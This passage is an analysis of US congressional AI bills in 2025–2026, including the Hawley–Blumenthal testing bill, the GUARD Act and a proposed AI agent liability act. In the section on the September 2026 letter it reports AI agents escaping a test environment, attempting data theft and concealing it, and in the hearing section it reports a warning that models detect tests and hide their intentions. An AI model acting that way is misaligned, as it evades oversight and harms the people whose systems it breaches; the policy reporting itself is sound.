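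| Audits | Power to audit "companies seeking licenses" | Testing of models, with outside assessors where feasible |
| Liability | Action by the oversight body, and private lawsuits | Fines of at least $1 million a day; no new right to sue |
| Export limits | Controls on advanced models, chips and related equipment | None |
| Public information | Public database that includes serious incidents | No duty to publish anything |

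The bill drops high-risk uses. A company that sells facial recognition to the police would have no duties under the bill unless its model was above the threshold, and facial recognition models are usually far below it.

The Energy Department would also be less independent than the licensing body in the framework. The president can dismiss the Energy secretary, a cabinet member, and the bill has none of the framework's conflict-of-interest rules. But an existing department can start work sooner than an agency that still needs offices and commissioners, and the Energy Department already runs national laboratories that handle classified work.

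In Hawley's release, Blumenthal described the bill as "providing the public with the information necessary" to benefit from AI while avoiding many of its pitfalls. The bill's text does little to support this. The testing is classified, the formal report goes to the developer, and the plan goes to Congress. Members could publish the plan, but a parent or hospital would have no right to learn how a particular model performed.

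The bill also doesn't require anyone to report an incident. It defines adverse incidents at length, but the program studies how likely they are, mainly by testing. If a released model helped someone shut down a power plant, the developer would have to tell the department about it only if the department had requested that kind of information.

### Lawsuits over data and defective products

On July 21, 2025, two months before they introduced the testing bill, Hawley and Blumenthal returned to enforcement through the courts with the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act. It would let people sue a company that used their personal data or copyrighted works without clear consent. A novelist whose books a developer had copied to train a chatbot could sue alone or join a class action. *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025), from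 Hawley's office, mentions the 2023 framework as the two senators' earlier work together. The bill goes further than the framework in one way, because the framework's data governance condition didn't require consent or payment. It went to the Judiciary Committee as S. 2367, and the bill tracker wtfvote.us's page *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* lists no action after that.

The day after the testing bill, Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act with Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, rather than with Blumenthal. The act would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims when a system harmed them. Hawley compared this to parents suing the maker of a defective toy car that injured their child (Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025)). The bill is close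 to what Woodrow Hartzog had recommended at the September 2023 hearing, and it is the nearest match to the framework's general right to sue.

### The GUARD Act

The child-safety bill, the GUARD Act, has gone further in the Senate than the testing bill. Hawley announced it with Blumenthal and other senators from both parties on October 28, 2025. It would ban AI companions (chatbots that simulate friendship or romance) for minors and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to hurt themselves. Companies would have to verify users' ages (Roll Call, 2025), and their chatbots would have to disclose that they aren't human.

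The Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026, while parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched (Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026)). The framework had a heading on protecting "consumers and kids," which the act turns into a prohibition with a defined product and defined victims. That is much easier to vote for than a regulator with powers over general-purpose models. The bill also went through Judiciary, where both sponsors sit, instead of Commerce.

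### Hawley and Murphy's bill on AI agents

On October 1, 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as finding and entering a website's database. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The account in 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, describes two kinds of liability, each of them both civil and criminal:

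- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could both bring cases. The framework had also proposed concurrent state enforcement, but the 2025 testing bill left it out. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

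The two bills would complement each other. If the Energy Department formally reported to a developer that its agent could break into hospital networks, the developer could hardly argue later that it didn't know. That risk might also make a developer less willing to let the department examine its agent closely, which is one reason to make participation compulsory.

Accounts differ on whether Hawley and Murphy have formally introduced the bill. The opening of Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, said that they had "announced" it. LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they had announced plans to introduce it, while Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that they had already introduced it. The release is the best evidence of the three, and senators who have filed a bill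 usually say so. It is therefore safest to treat the bill as announced on October 1 but not confirmed as introduced.

### The September 2026 letter

The testing bill attracted little attention for most of a year. Senator Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested her support might be enough to get the bill considered, because she chaired a Commerce Committee subcommittee, but warned that industry opposition could still stop it.

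In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the companies' products could threaten humanity's survival. AI companies had also disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, including government websites. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the senators argued that swarms of rogue agents had removed any doubt about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

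The bill doesn't address the best-known of these incidents especially well. According to 葉, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, tried to steal data from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and hid what they had done. Because the agents escaped during testing, a ban on releasing models wouldn't have stopped them. The duty to participate might have helped, since it applies before release, but only if the department had already examined the model and the developer had acted on its findings.

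Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Hawley gave a more modest reason for the bill in mid-September. He said he welcomed that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, and wanted to "put a little more process around it" so that it would continue. That is a good argument for this bill, which mostly makes an existing voluntary practice compulsory and falls well short of the licensing regime he had backed three years earlier.

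### Thune, Johnson and Trump

On September 14, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, said of the most advanced models, "Guardrails there make sense to me," and that Congress had a job to do. But he wanted a "light touch," and Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) reported in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* that he was working on a different bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. His openness therefore helped AI legislation in general more than it helped S. 2938.

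On the same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson conceded that Congress "may need to do something." The next day he said AI companies could regulate themselves and didn't need the government to slow them down. He also signaled that the House wouldn't act on AI before a six-week recess that ended after the election.

President Trump rejected the whole idea. He called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On September 29, he and Johnson met AI executives at the White House, where the companies signed voluntary safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding." Republicans who didn't want to vote for compulsory testing could now cite these commitments instead. In July 2023, Blumenthal had called similar promises unenforceable.

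### The September 30 hearing

The next day, Hawley chaired a Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents. He spent much of it on liability and the bill he was about to announce with Murphy. He said that an agent is a product, and that if a company makes one recklessly and it crashes a hospital emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible. Blumenthal urged support for the testing bill, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). As in 2023, Hawley emphasized the courts, while Blumenthal emphasized a public authority.

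Hawley said he had also invited Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI replied that it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and was working with Congress on safety legislation.

Most Republicans on the subcommittee stayed closer to Trump than to their chairman. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China, though Ashley Moody of Florida asked about transparency and incident reporting. Democrats wanted mandatory standards and reviews. If other Republican senators agree with Scott and Ernst, Hawley will have trouble reaching 60 votes.

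The witnesses asked for more than S. 2938 offers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, wanted independent researchers to have the same access as employees throughout a model's development, including during internal use. He also warned that models are getting better at detecting tests and could hide their intentions. This is a problem for any testing program, especially one that tests only once, just before release. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, pointed out that hacking laws often require proof of intent, which is hard to establish when a machine did the hacking. He recommended strict liability for developers when a cyber incident causes death or serious injury, a stricter standard than the Hawley–Murphy bill's test of reasonable precautions.

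### Where the bill stood in the fall of 2026

The Senate referred S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced and had recorded no further action on it a year later. Its sponsors were still asking for a vote in September 2026.

Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee and had blocked Hawley's Section 230 bill in 2023, was negotiating a separate draft with Thune and Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the draft would let the government stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, while companies could challenge the decision in court. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators hadn't published a text and were still discussing how much power to give the government. S. 2938's main omission is a power to block releases, so the draft from two Republican leaders and a Democrat may turn out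 closer to licensing than Blumenthal and Hawley's own bill.

Those talks had stalled by the end of September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that there was no bipartisan agreement yet and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, wasn't part of the talks and opposed a light-touch approach. She later published her own framework on catastrophic AI risks, as reported in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The stall in this rival effort probably gives Hawley and Blumenthal little opening, since the chairman decides what the committee votes on and its top Democrat is promoting a third plan.

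Skipping the committee, as Hawley had tried to do in 2023, would be no easier. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported on October 1 that a Republican had blocked an AI safety bill from Virginia Democrat Mark Warner. The leading proposal in the House is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would have large developers publish their own safety frameworks and give federal responsibility to the Commerce Department. Even if S. 2938 passed the Senate, the House would start from a different design.

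The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then lapse. To become law before that, S. 2938 would need approval from a committee whose chairman has his own draft, 60 votes in the Senate, passage by a House whose speaker prefers self-regulation, and the signature of a president who calls the danger a hoax. Hawley and Blumenthal will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in the next Congress if they still want it to become law.
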